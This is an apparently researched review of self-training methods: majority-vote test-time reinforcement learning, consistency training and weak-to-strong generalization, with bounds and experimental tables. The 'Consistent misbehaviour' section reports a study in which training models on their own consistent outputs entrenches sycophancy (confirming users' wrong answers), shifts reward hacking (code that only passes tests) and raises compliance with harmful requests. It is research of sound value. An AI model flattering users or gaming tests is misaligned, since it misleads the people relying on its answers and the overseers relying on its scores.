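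In one run, the 1.5B model trained on 2025 AIME questions, almost none of which it could solve. Nearly all its labels were wrong throughout. The share of samples that gave the most common answer still rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Anyone tracking only that share would have thought training was going well.

### Correct rewards from wrong labels

Surprisingly, the method works even on hard questions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the 2024 AIME, only 37% of its majority labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the label, even though the label is also wrong. This was common because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answers made up only 16.6% of its responses.

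If the label is wrong, responses that match it get a reward of 1 and correct responses get 0. Both rewards are wrong, so if *f* is the share of responses that match the label and *c* is the share that are correct, the share of correct rewards is 1 − *f* − *c*. Suppose that among 32 responses, five match the wrong label, two are correct, and 25 give various other wrong answers. Then 25 of the 32 rewards, or 78%, are correct. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which 18 responses share a wrong answer, ten are correct, and four give other wrong answers. Only four rewards are then correct. For a judge that chooses between two verdicts, every reward is wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

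The 78% is also less comforting than it looks, because all five responses that earn a reward are wrong. The usual algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so a rewarded response gets a weight of

√((1 − *f*) / *f*)

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that this weight is largest when the majority is weakest. Each of the five responses gets a weight of 2.3, while each of the 18 gets 0.9. Together, the five push the model 73% as hard as the 18, although they are much weaker evidence.

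Shen and colleagues checked the rewards during a run on MATH-500. Reward accuracy was high throughout but fell slightly, from 94.7% at the start to 94.2% at the end. In the last part of the run, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong responses. For a different small model on the 2024 AIME, only 61% of rewards were correct. Lucky hits depend on the model's wrong answers being scattered, and training on the most common answer makes them less scattered.

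A unanimous wrong answer gives every response the same reward, so it can change only through what the model learns from other questions.

### What happened to individual problems

Average accuracy, like PGR, doesn't show which problems changed. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) measured the share of correct responses to each problem throughout training. They averaged the first three checkpoints to get the initial value and the last five to get the final value.

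| Category | Initial share correct | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 70% | at least 60% |
| Degraded | at least 50% | more than 20 points below the initial value |
| Learned | below 15% | at least 50% |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to below 70% | more than 15 points below the initial value |
| Marginal stable | 15% to below 70% | no more than 15 points below the initial value |
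| Always wrong | below 15% | below 50% |

Across three small models and two mathematics tests, the models always solved 44.5% of problems, learned to solve 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve, and that the model gets worse at 31 times as many problems as it learns to solve.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. A fall from 80% to 55% counts as degraded, but a rise from 20% to 100% counts as "marginal stable", so the categories hide many real improvements. A problem needs to gain at least 35 points to count as learned but lose only 20 to count as degraded. The first two definitions also overlap slightly, since a problem that falls from 95% to 65% fits both.

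The results for MATH-500 differ greatly between models.

| | Accuracy before and after | Always right | Learned | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% → 52.1% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% → 81.0% | 63.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 74.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Qwen3-4B gained 36 points while learning almost no new problems by this definition. Nearly all of that gain must have come from problems it already solved some of the time, or from training before the third checkpoint, which counts as the initial period. The model got worse on very few problems.

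Llama's figures are harder to believe. Its average accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points, so it can't have ended above 37%. Even if every other category ended as high as its definition allows, the model's final accuracy would be about 45%, not the reported 52.1%. The accuracy may come from a different checkpoint than the categories. Other researchers also got better results with the same model and test. Zuo and colleagues reached 61.6%, and Wang and colleagues found that their adapted model still solved about 90% of the problems that its original majority vote had got right. Llama probably did get worse at some problems, but 53.8% is not a reliable estimate of their share.

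The degraded problems also show where the simple update rule fails. Each started with at least 50% of responses correct, so self-agreement alone should have raised most of them toward 100%. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems worsens performance on easier ones. If so, a wrong majority answer can lower accuracy on other questions, just as a correct one can raise it.

Among Llama's MATH-500 problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the early period the extinction window, because the correct answer is still common enough to save. They track it with the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate rises while the majority is contested and falls once one answer dominates, usually before accuracy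 visibly drops. Calculating it doesn't require true labels, but it doesn't show whether the dominant answer is correct.

Damage was most common on problems of medium difficulty for the model. On very hard problems, wrong answers were too scattered to form a majority, and on easy ones the majority was already right.

### Abstaining from weak majorities

A developer can withhold the reward when the vote is close. Under the simple rule, the model's mix of answers to an unrewarded question stays the same, so a correct minority answer survives, and progress on other questions may later make it the majority answer.

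Yan and colleagues reward the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise rare answers if the model was uncertain when it wrote them, as measured by how spread out its word-by-word probabilities were. With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 16.8% under ordinary test-time reinforcement learning. On the Minerva science problems, the ordinary method peaked at 14.5% and then broke down, while the new one reached 41.6%. The two methods scored within a tenth of a point of each other on MATH-500 and graduate-level science, and a smaller model did slightly worse on Minerva with the new method. Because the method combines abstention with penalties and scaled rewards, these results don't show how much abstention contributes.

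In the two earlier examples, the thresholds block the wrong answer with five of 32 votes but accept the one with 18, which has 56% of the votes and leads by 25 points. They would also block a correct answer that has 30% of the votes against 14 scattered rivals, even though training on it would have worked very well. Abstention therefore protects against weak wrong majorities but not strong ones, and it also discards some good labels.

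Lin and colleagues use the flip rate instead of a fixed threshold. They reduce rewards while a problem's label keeps changing, give a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and skip most updates on problems where a once-contested answer has become dominant. For Llama on MATH-500, this cut the share of degraded and marginally degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised accuracy from 52.1% to 57.3%. A rival method that weights votes by the model's confidence reached 61.7% accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of damaged problems fell from 15.8% to 5.4%, but accuracy rose by only one point.

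Wang and colleagues keep examples with close votes but make smaller updates on them. Their method matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. They present it only as a remedy for sampling noise, because the votes can't be used to correct a wrong majority.

Correcting a wrong majority vote takes outside information. This can come from tools that check the votes, as in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or from true labels on other questions. Shen and colleagues used such labels to train a second model to recognise wrong majorities and correct minorities. During the loop, this model checks the most common answer, then the second most common if it rejects the first. If neither passes, no response gets a reward. On one set of 92,160 responses, this reduced reward errors from 5,100 to 3,365. The trained models beat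 ordinary test-time reinforcement learning in all nine comparisons. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than one point, but that closed two-thirds of the gap to training with true answers. The checking model is also a fixed outside filter, so over many rounds the errors it misses could shape the result.

### Consistent misbehaviour

Agreement can favour a bad habit the same way it favours a wrong answer. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a UK AI Security Institute study, using open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had deliberately trained each model to have one of four faults.

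- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that only works for the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on material such as risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on a misleading cue, such as a restaurant review's mention of "ambiance".
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

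The researchers then had each model label new examples for itself and fine-tuned it on the results. One labelling method samples three responses and keeps the one the model gives the highest average probability. Another keeps a response only if the model gives a consistent answer in a different format. The researchers also tested two methods that do not select examples. Both train a model to react to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue, but one matches the model's text and the other matches its internal activations.

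| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Average change, matching text | Average change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. When models of two sizes labelled the same prompts, their labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Two samples from a sycophantic model will usually agree, so a consistency filter keeps them.

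In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on a single response to each prompt, with no selection. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, so selection can't be the only cause of those decreases. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, but it rose by 4.2 when the model chose its most probable sample and by 7.8 when it revised its own drafts. Retraining a model on its own output thus seems to weaken its unstable faults, while selection and revision strengthen sycophancy. How selection has this effect remains partly unexplained, because higher-scoring samples were usually only slightly more or less likely to show a fault than lower-scoring ones.

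The results depend heavily on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and did not change in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier work had found that matching responses across prompts reduces sycophancy, but it used ordinary models, whose responses to neutral prompts were mostly honest. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the responses they learned to repeat were often sycophantic too. At 70 billion parameters, where the researchers had the resources for only one run per setting, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased.

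These experiments used a single round of labelling and retraining. If later rounds kept favouring the same responses, the effect on sycophancy would grow, though nobody measured this. One round also changed behaviour it was not meant to change. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

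## When a student can correct errors it was trained on

A student can answer a question correctly even though its training label for that question was wrong, which is called pseudolabel correction. It can also correctly answer kinds of questions that had no labels, which is called coverage expansion. Both can happen because a model's answers to similar questions are linked. If a student gives the same answer to two versions of a question, and only one version is labeled correctly, it can't fit both labels. Lang and colleagues used this idea to derive bounds on the student's error.

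### A teacher that knows two words

Their example is a teacher that sorts film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. Some labels are wrong, since a favourable review can contain "horrible".

Whether the student copies those errors depends on how it represents a review. A student that sees only word counts can fit the weak labels perfectly by relying on the same two words. It then repeats every error and can only guess about the other reviews. Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This student could not reproduce the two-word rule exactly.

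The theory uses four definitions.

- The covered set *S* contains the examples that the teacher labels, and the uncovered set *T* contains the rest. For examples whose true class is *i*, these are *S*ᵢ and *T*ᵢ. A share *α*ᵢ of *S*ᵢ has wrong labels.
- The neighbourhood *N*(*x*) contains the examples similar to *x*. For the film reviews, these are paraphrases.
- A student is robust at *x* if it gives *x* the same answer as its neighbours. A looser version allows it to disagree with a small share of them.
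- Expansion means that groups of examples in one set have many neighbours in another. A set *B* expands to a set *A* with constants *c* and *q* if every group *U* that makes up more than a share *q* of *B* satisfies P(*N*(*U*) | *A*) > *c* · P(*U* | *B*).

For example, if *c* is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of *B* must have neighbours that make up more than 5% of *A*. The condition only has to hold for groups that some version of the student would get right or wrong together.

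### The bound on correction

Let *f* be the student, *y* the true labels and *ỹ* the weak labels, and let err(*f*, *y* | *S*ᵢ) be the share of *S*ᵢ on which *f* and *y* differ. If the correctly labelled examples expand to the wrongly labelled ones, and the student is robust and fits the weak labels on enough of *S*ᵢ, then

err(*f*, *y* | *S*ᵢ) ≤ [2*α*ᵢ / (1 − 2*α*ᵢ)] · P(*f* not robust | *S*ᵢ) + err(*f*, *ỹ* | *S*ᵢ) + *α*ᵢ(1 − 3*c*/2)

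The first term penalizes examples where the student's answer changes between paraphrases. The second is the student's disagreement with its training labels. The third is the teacher's error rate, reduced by an amount that grows with expansion. Without expansion, *c* is 0, and a fully robust student's error could be as high as the teacher's error plus the disagreement. With enough expansion, the total falls below *α*ᵢ, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher.

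Lang and colleagues trained the film-review student five times and reported the worst error in each category. They used a tighter version of the formula to calculate the bounds for labelled reviews.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error on the reviews it labelled | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error on those reviews | 5% | 37% |
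| Student's actual error on those reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews the teacher never labelled | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but was slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. The second result hides corrections as well as new errors. The student disagreed with 29% of the weak labels on positive reviews. With only two classes, these figures imply that it corrected roughly 13 or 14 of the teacher's 33 percentage points of error and added 15 or 16 points of its own. (The estimate is rough because the worst figures may come from different runs.)

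This evidence comes from one dataset and one kind of embedding. The bounds in the table also match the formula only if the student is robust almost everywhere. Measuring *c* requires true labels to separate the correctly labelled examples from the wrongly labelled ones, and checking every group exactly is computationally infeasible. Lang and colleagues trained many classifiers to search for the group with the least expansion, but this search could miss it. A developer without true labels therefore can't use the theory to certify a student, though the theory does explain which errors a student is likely to correct.

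### What changes after a perfect filter

For uncovered examples, Lang and colleagues' main bound requires *T*ᵢ to expand to both the correctly and the wrongly labelled examples:

err(*f*, *y* | *T*ᵢ) ≤ [1 + *α*ᵢ / (1 − 2*α*ᵢ)] · P(*f* not robust | *T*ᵢ) + max(*q*, [err(*f*, *ỹ* | *S*ᵢ) − *cα*ᵢ] / [*c*(1 − 2*α*ᵢ)])

Subtracting *cα*ᵢ allows for useful disagreement. If the student is right about an uncovered review with a mislabelled neighbour, it should disagree with that neighbour's label. Blum and Mitchell's co-training guarantee is a special case of this bound.

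An oracle filter removes every wrong label, so *α*ᵢ becomes 0 and each of the teacher's errors moves from the covered set to the uncovered set. Getting those questions right then depends on coverage expansion rather than label correction. The two bounds above no longer apply as stated, because both require expansion to a set of wrongly labelled examples that is now empty.

A third bound, in the paper's appendix, only requires uncovered examples to expand to correctly labelled ones:

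err(*f*, *y* | *T*ᵢ) ≤ P(*f* not robust | *T*ᵢ) + max(*q*, err(*f*, *ỹ* | *S*ᵢ) / [*c*(1 − *α*ᵢ)])

Lang and colleagues assume throughout that some labels are wrong, but the proof of this bound also works when *α*ᵢ is 0.

1. Take the uncovered questions that the student gets wrong and on which it is robust.
2. If they make up more than a share *q* of the uncovered set, expansion gives them many correctly labelled neighbours.
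3. Because the student is robust, it gives enough of those neighbours the same wrong answer.
4. It therefore disagrees with their labels, so a student that fits the kept labels well can't make many such mistakes.

After an oracle filter, the last term of the bound is the larger of *q* and the student's error on the kept examples divided by *c*. For example, if the student errs on 2% of the kept examples, *c* is 0.5 and *q* is 1%, this term is 4%. If the student is also not robust on 3% of the uncovered examples, its error on the uncovered examples is at most 3% + 4% = 7%.

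The film reviews show roughly how much the filter helps. Ignoring *q* and assuming full robustness, the appendix's error bound on the never-labelled reviews is 84% for negative ones and 58% for positive ones, both worse than guessing. Much of that comes from counting the student's useful disagreement with the teacher as error. Counting only the correctly labelled reviews lowers the same student's bounds to roughly 18% and 31%, close to the errors of 16% and 29% in the table. A student retrained on the filtered labels would have somewhat different figures.

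A student can have a low average error on the new uncovered set and still fail on the questions the teacher got wrong. Suppose the set has 900 questions that the teacher never labelled and 100 from which the filter removed a wrong label. A student that gets 10% of the set wrong could be wrong on exactly those 100. The proof also applies to the 100 questions alone, but only if they have correctly labelled neighbours of their own.

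An agreement filter can break this condition even if every label it keeps is correct. Suppose that before training, the student gives the same wrong answer to a question and all its neighbours. The filter drops every correctly labelled neighbour because the label differs from the student's answer. The question then has no correctly labelled neighbours in the kept data, so the bound gives no reason to expect training to correct the student's mistake.

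### Scattered errors and blind spots

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no questions form 100 groups of ten paraphrases, and the student gives the same answer to every question in a group. The teacher gets 200 questions wrong. The student fits the teacher's labels as well as it can, so it gives the majority label in each group.

| How the 200 errors fall | Student's errors without a filter | Student's errors after an oracle filter |
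|---|---|---|
| Two in each of the 100 groups | 0 | 0 |
| Eight in each of 25 groups | 250 | 0 |
| Ten in each of 20 groups | 200 | Up to 200 |

When the errors are scattered, with two wrong labels and eight correct ones in each group, the student could fit the wrong labels only by getting the other eight wrong. It corrects all the errors without a filter. When eight labels in a group are wrong, the student learns the wrong answer and also misses the two questions the teacher got right. The oracle filter helps most in this case because it leaves only the two correct labels in each group.

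The last row shows a coherent blind spot. No labels remain in the affected groups, so the theory's *c* is 0 for those questions. The student can get them right only by using what it already knew or patterns from other groups that also apply to them.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, describe how such a pattern can extend to harder questions. They divide the useful features of an example into easy ones, which both models can use, and hard ones, which only the student can use. When an example contains both, the teacher labels it correctly using the easy feature, and the student can learn from that label what the hard feature means. The student can then answer questions that have only the hard feature. For example, a review that calls a film "incredible" and also mentions that the reviewer stayed for a second showing could teach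 the student that staying for a second showing is a good sign.

In this model, the number of examples with both features limits how well the student learns the hard one much more than the total size of the dataset does. When Shin and colleagues varied this number in simulated data, a student with very few such examples could struggle even on easy questions, while one with many approached the accuracy of a student trained on true labels. A filter should therefore keep correctly labelled examples that resemble the ones it drops. A filter that keeps only the easiest examples could discard them. To find such examples, Shin and colleagues set aside those on which the teacher has low confidence, then look for the remaining examples whose features are most similar to the ones set aside.

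The student must also be able to represent the hard feature. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a case in which the student learns easy features of the task from its teacher and draws on its own broader pretraining for features the teacher can't capture.

### Improvement as disagreement

A student that corrects its teacher has to disagree with it. For tasks where a model predicts a number, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how much improvement that disagreement guarantees. They measure the distance between two functions by their average squared difference, *d*(*f*, *g*) = E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²], and prove that

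*d*(student, truth) ≤ *d*(teacher, truth) − *d*(student, teacher)

If the teacher's squared error is 10 and the student's squared disagreement with it is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof assumes that the set of functions the student can represent includes the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Training picks the function in this set closest to the teacher, so the line from the student to the teacher makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from the student to the truth. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. When only a linear final layer is trained, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the improvement equals the disagreement.

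Charikar and colleagues found that the student's improvement over its teacher nearly equaled its disagreement with the teacher in simulations, in predictions of molecular properties, and in scoring essays and French reviews. On two of the three molecular datasets, however, subtracting the disagreement from the teacher's error sometimes gave a negative estimate of the student's error, even though squared error can't be negative. The theorem covers predictions of numbers, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, with an extra error term for some students whose functions do not form a convex set.

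Selecting for agreement reduces the disagreement between student and teacher, which measures how much the student improves on the teacher. Suppose a filter keeps an example only if the untrained student's prediction is within 0.1 of the teacher's. The average squared disagreement on the kept examples is then at most 0.01 before training, and fitting the student to the teacher can't increase it. In the linear case, the trained student's squared error on those examples is therefore at most 0.01 lower than the teacher's. The filter may still have removed many wrong labels, but the student can hardly correct those that remain.

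However, more disagreement with the teacher does not always mean a better student. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the less capable one learned from the more capable one, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. Li and Cai give an example in which the same disagreement can accompany either a gain or a loss. Each input has three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1 at random, and the student can't use *v*. The teacher predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z*, and their squared disagreement is 1. If the truth is −*u*/2 − *v*, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's. If the truth is *u*/2 + *v*, it is 1 higher. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so a developer needs true labels to tell whether the student has improved.

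### When the teacher and student see different groups

The mix of examples also matters. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data with a misleading pattern that holds for most examples. For instance, most photographs of cows show a pasture and most of camels show a desert, so a model can learn to identify the background instead of the animal. Cows in deserts and camels in pastures form the minority group.

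Let *η*_ℓ be the minority's share of the true labels that train the teacher, and *η*_u its share of the examples that the teacher then labels for the student. In the regression model, the student always beats its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, it may not, even with unlimited weak labels. Its improvement over the teacher tends to shrink as (*η*_u − *η*_ℓ)² grows.

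Liu and colleagues found the same tendency on four image datasets. Adding minority examples to the student's data helped when the teacher had learned from balanced data. But if the teacher's data had few or no minority examples, the student outperformed the teacher most reliably when the student's data were just as unbalanced, and more balanced data made the improvement smaller. A likely reason is that such a teacher labels minority examples poorly, and a balanced set contains many more of them.

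Their remedy starts with ordinary weak-to-strong training and adds a second stage.

1. Select the examples on which the trained student is most confident, whether or not it agrees with the weak label.
2. Retrain the student on the weak labels for those examples, using a loss that limits the effect of labels it finds very improbable.

The loss is (1 − *p*^*k*)/*k*, where *p* is the probability the student gives to the weak label and *k* is a setting between 0 and 1. It never exceeds 1/*k*, while the usual loss, −log *p*, grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. This loss therefore pushes the student less strongly to copy a weak label to which it gives a low probability.

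Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and group shares. With a biased teacher and a balanced set of examples, selecting examples contributed more than changing the loss. Using all the examples in the second stage instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group by 3.7 to 8.6 points on the three datasets where that group is clearly defined. Yet the confident examples contained a smaller share of the minority group than the full set. Dropping examples from a minority group can therefore help that group if the teacher's labels for it are bad enough. These students trained only a final classifier on fixed image features, so the result may not carry over to language models whose weights all change.

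### Whether a strong enough student learns the errors too

In the film-review example, the student improved on its teacher partly because it couldn't reproduce the two-word rule. A more capable model could easily check which of the two words appears more often. This suggests that students might stop correcting their teachers' errors once they can imitate them exactly.

Bayesian reasoning makes the worry precise. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with several hypotheses and shifts its belief toward those that best predict the data. Suppose one hypothesis is that the labels are true apart from random errors in 10% of cases, and another is the teacher's exact rule. After 100 labels, of which ten are wrong, the data favour the teacher's rule by a factor of

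1 / (0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴

Even if the student started out favouring the first hypothesis by a trillion to 1, it would end up favouring the teacher's rule by about 130 to 1.

An oracle filter stops evidence for the teacher's rule from building up. The truth and the teacher's rule both predict all 90 remaining labels perfectly, so which one the student learns depends on its initial beliefs. An agreement filter offers less protection because every shared error it keeps adds evidence for the teacher's rule. Giving each weak label less influence only delays the student's adoption of that rule unless the labels' total influence is also limited.

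Real students differ from this ideal learner. They train for a limited number of steps, and a larger model can't necessarily reproduce a smaller one's behaviour exactly. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors.

Theoretical work on simpler models supports part of the worry. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression with a student and teacher of the same type, trained until they fit their data as well as possible. The student beats its teacher only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because with too few it learns too little about the task and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that in small neural networks with plenty of data, the student corrects labels early in training, and further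 training can make it worse.

A supervisor trained on human verdicts may be especially prone to learning the errors in them, because human mistakes may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's. It could predict the labels better by learning what a reviewer would approve than by learning what is true.

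## Weak-to-strong experiments with and without filtering

Whether a student copies its teacher's errors depends on how it represents the questions. Nobody can work that out in advance, so researchers have had to train students and test them. The best-known early experiments used no filter, and they show how much harm a filter would have to prevent.

### Students trained on every weak label

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They turned their 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions. In chess, the student had to find the best first move in a puzzle, and on the reward-model data it had to predict which response people preferred.

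Plain fine-tuning on all the weak labels gave very different results on the three tasks. On the language datasets, PGR was above 20% even with the weakest teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers, could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, and fell as the student grew. In reward modeling, the only one of the three tasks in which the student was learning to be a supervisor, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

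Part of the shortfall came from the student copying its teacher's errors. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The student must have been learning how the teacher errs rather than memorising examples, because it had not yet seen any example twice. Oh and colleagues later derived the same rise and fall for small networks.

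To estimate how much overfitting to the weak labels hurts the student, Burns and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the true labels peaked. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward-model data and 15 on the language datasets, compared with training to the end. Stopping when accuracy on the weak labels peaked gained only about 5 points on the language datasets. Finding the ideal stopping point requires true labels, so this method can't be used to prevent overfitting when only weak labels are available. It also slightly overstates the gain, because it picks the peak of a noisy curve.

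Larger students agreed less often with their teachers' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to imitate and were trained to the end. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data are limited. In tests with artificial teachers, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. The trend may therefore not hold for human errors, which a large model has had many chances to learn.

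Their most successful remedy on the language datasets was a confidence loss, which trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer:

target = (1 − *α*) · weak label + *α* · student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. With *α* at 0.5, the target is 0.35, so training now favours "no". With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few settings, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. The loss slightly hurt small students, and on some datasets it did not help.

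The confidence loss acts partly like a filter, since it reduces the influence of teacher labels that differ from the student's answers. But where an agreement filter would drop those questions from the training data, the confidence loss keeps them and partly replaces the teacher's answer with the student's.

Another test suggests that the activations of weakly trained students encode some correct answers that the students don't give. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier to predict the answer from a student's activations. The classifier was 72% accurate before the student was fine-tuned and 78% accurate after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations, although the student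 still repeated some of its teacher's errors.

The reward-model task remained the hardest. Fine-tuning the student first on the conversation text, without preference labels, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. Also stopping training at the ideal point brought PGR to about 30% to 40%.

### A filter that reads the teacher's activations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the closest direct test of filtering. They scored the teacher's labels for a new dataset with a predictor of correctness based on the teacher's activations, kept the *n* highest-scoring labels, and fine-tuned the student on those.

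For general knowledge, they trained the predictor on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and applied it to five other multiple-choice sets. They set *n* to the number of labels the teacher had got right, up to a limit of 2,000. Ranking the examples used no true labels from the new dataset, but setting *n* this way did, so a developer without those labels would have to estimate *n*. Where the limit did not apply, a perfect predictor would have kept exactly the examples that an oracle filter keeps, so the purity figures measure how close the predictor came to the oracle.

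| Dataset | Purity with OLMo2-1B as teacher | Purity with Qwen3-0.6B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 100% | 100% |
| SciQ (science) | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 75.5% | 90.5% |

The results in the first three rows are surprisingly good. OLMo2-1B got only 33.4% of the ARC-Challenge test questions right, yet its activations seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Overlapping data could explain this. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues report about 100,000 labelled examples available from it. The training file usually distributed with MMLU has about 100,000 questions, taken from older tests including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the predictor was trained on that file, its training data included the true labels for many of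 the questions it later scored, and SciQ and SocialIQA are the fairer tests.

The next table gives the average accuracy over all five datasets for the largest OLMo2 student, whose teacher scored 43.1%. "Recovery", the paper's alternative to PGR, is measured from the untrained student's accuracy.

| Training data for OLMo2-13B | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
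| Unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Labels with high teacher confidence | 75.1% | 18% | 84% |
| Labels on which two teachers agree | 76.7% | 39% | 88% |
| Labels chosen by a public reward model | 78.4% | 62% | 93% |
| Labels chosen by the predictor | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

The predictor helped this student far more than the other filters. Students trained on the examples it selected also scored within a point of those trained on true labels at all eight model sizes tested. Uzunoğlu and colleagues count the 0.3-point shortfall for OLMo2-13B as statistically significant (*p* = 0.026), but they ran a one-sided test after seeing which student had scored higher. Doubling the *p*-values corrects for this and leaves none of the eight differences significant at the 5% level.

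Filtering by agreement between two weak teachers was much less reliable. It helped the larger OLMo2 students, but the three largest Qwen3 students did worse with it than with no filter. Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 86.0% to 85.1%. Errors shared by the teachers and the loss of hard questions could both cause this.

The true-label student trained on a random sample of *n* questions, as many as the filtered student. The result therefore means that the questions a weak teacher gets right can be about as useful as an equal number of random questions with true labels. Filtering still leaves less data to train on. If the teacher is right on a third of a dataset, having true labels for all of it would provide three times as many training questions.

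These averages also put a lower limit on the share of the teacher's errors that the student avoids. The teacher was wrong on 56.9% of the test questions. Even if OLMo2-13B trained on filtered data answered correctly every question the teacher did, it must also have answered about two-thirds of the others correctly. But by the same calculation, the student could answer at least 54% of those questions before any training, so it already had most of this ability.

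### What made the chess students better

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess to examine why the filter worked, because every puzzle on the website Lichess has a difficulty rating and a chess engine can judge any move. They trained the predictor on labelled Lichess puzzles and each student on 50,000 others. The predictor favoured easy puzzles, so they built two more training sets to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of correct labels.

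The difficulty-matched set had the same mix of ratings as the predictor's selection, but its puzzles were picked at random within each rating band, so its labels were about as inaccurate as unfiltered ones. The relabelled set contained the predictor's selected puzzles, with the official solution in place of the teacher's move. The table shows the accuracy of students trained on each set, with Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher.

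| Student | Unfiltered | Difficulty-matched | Predictor | Predictor, relabelled | Random puzzles, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% | 36.2% | 37.0% |
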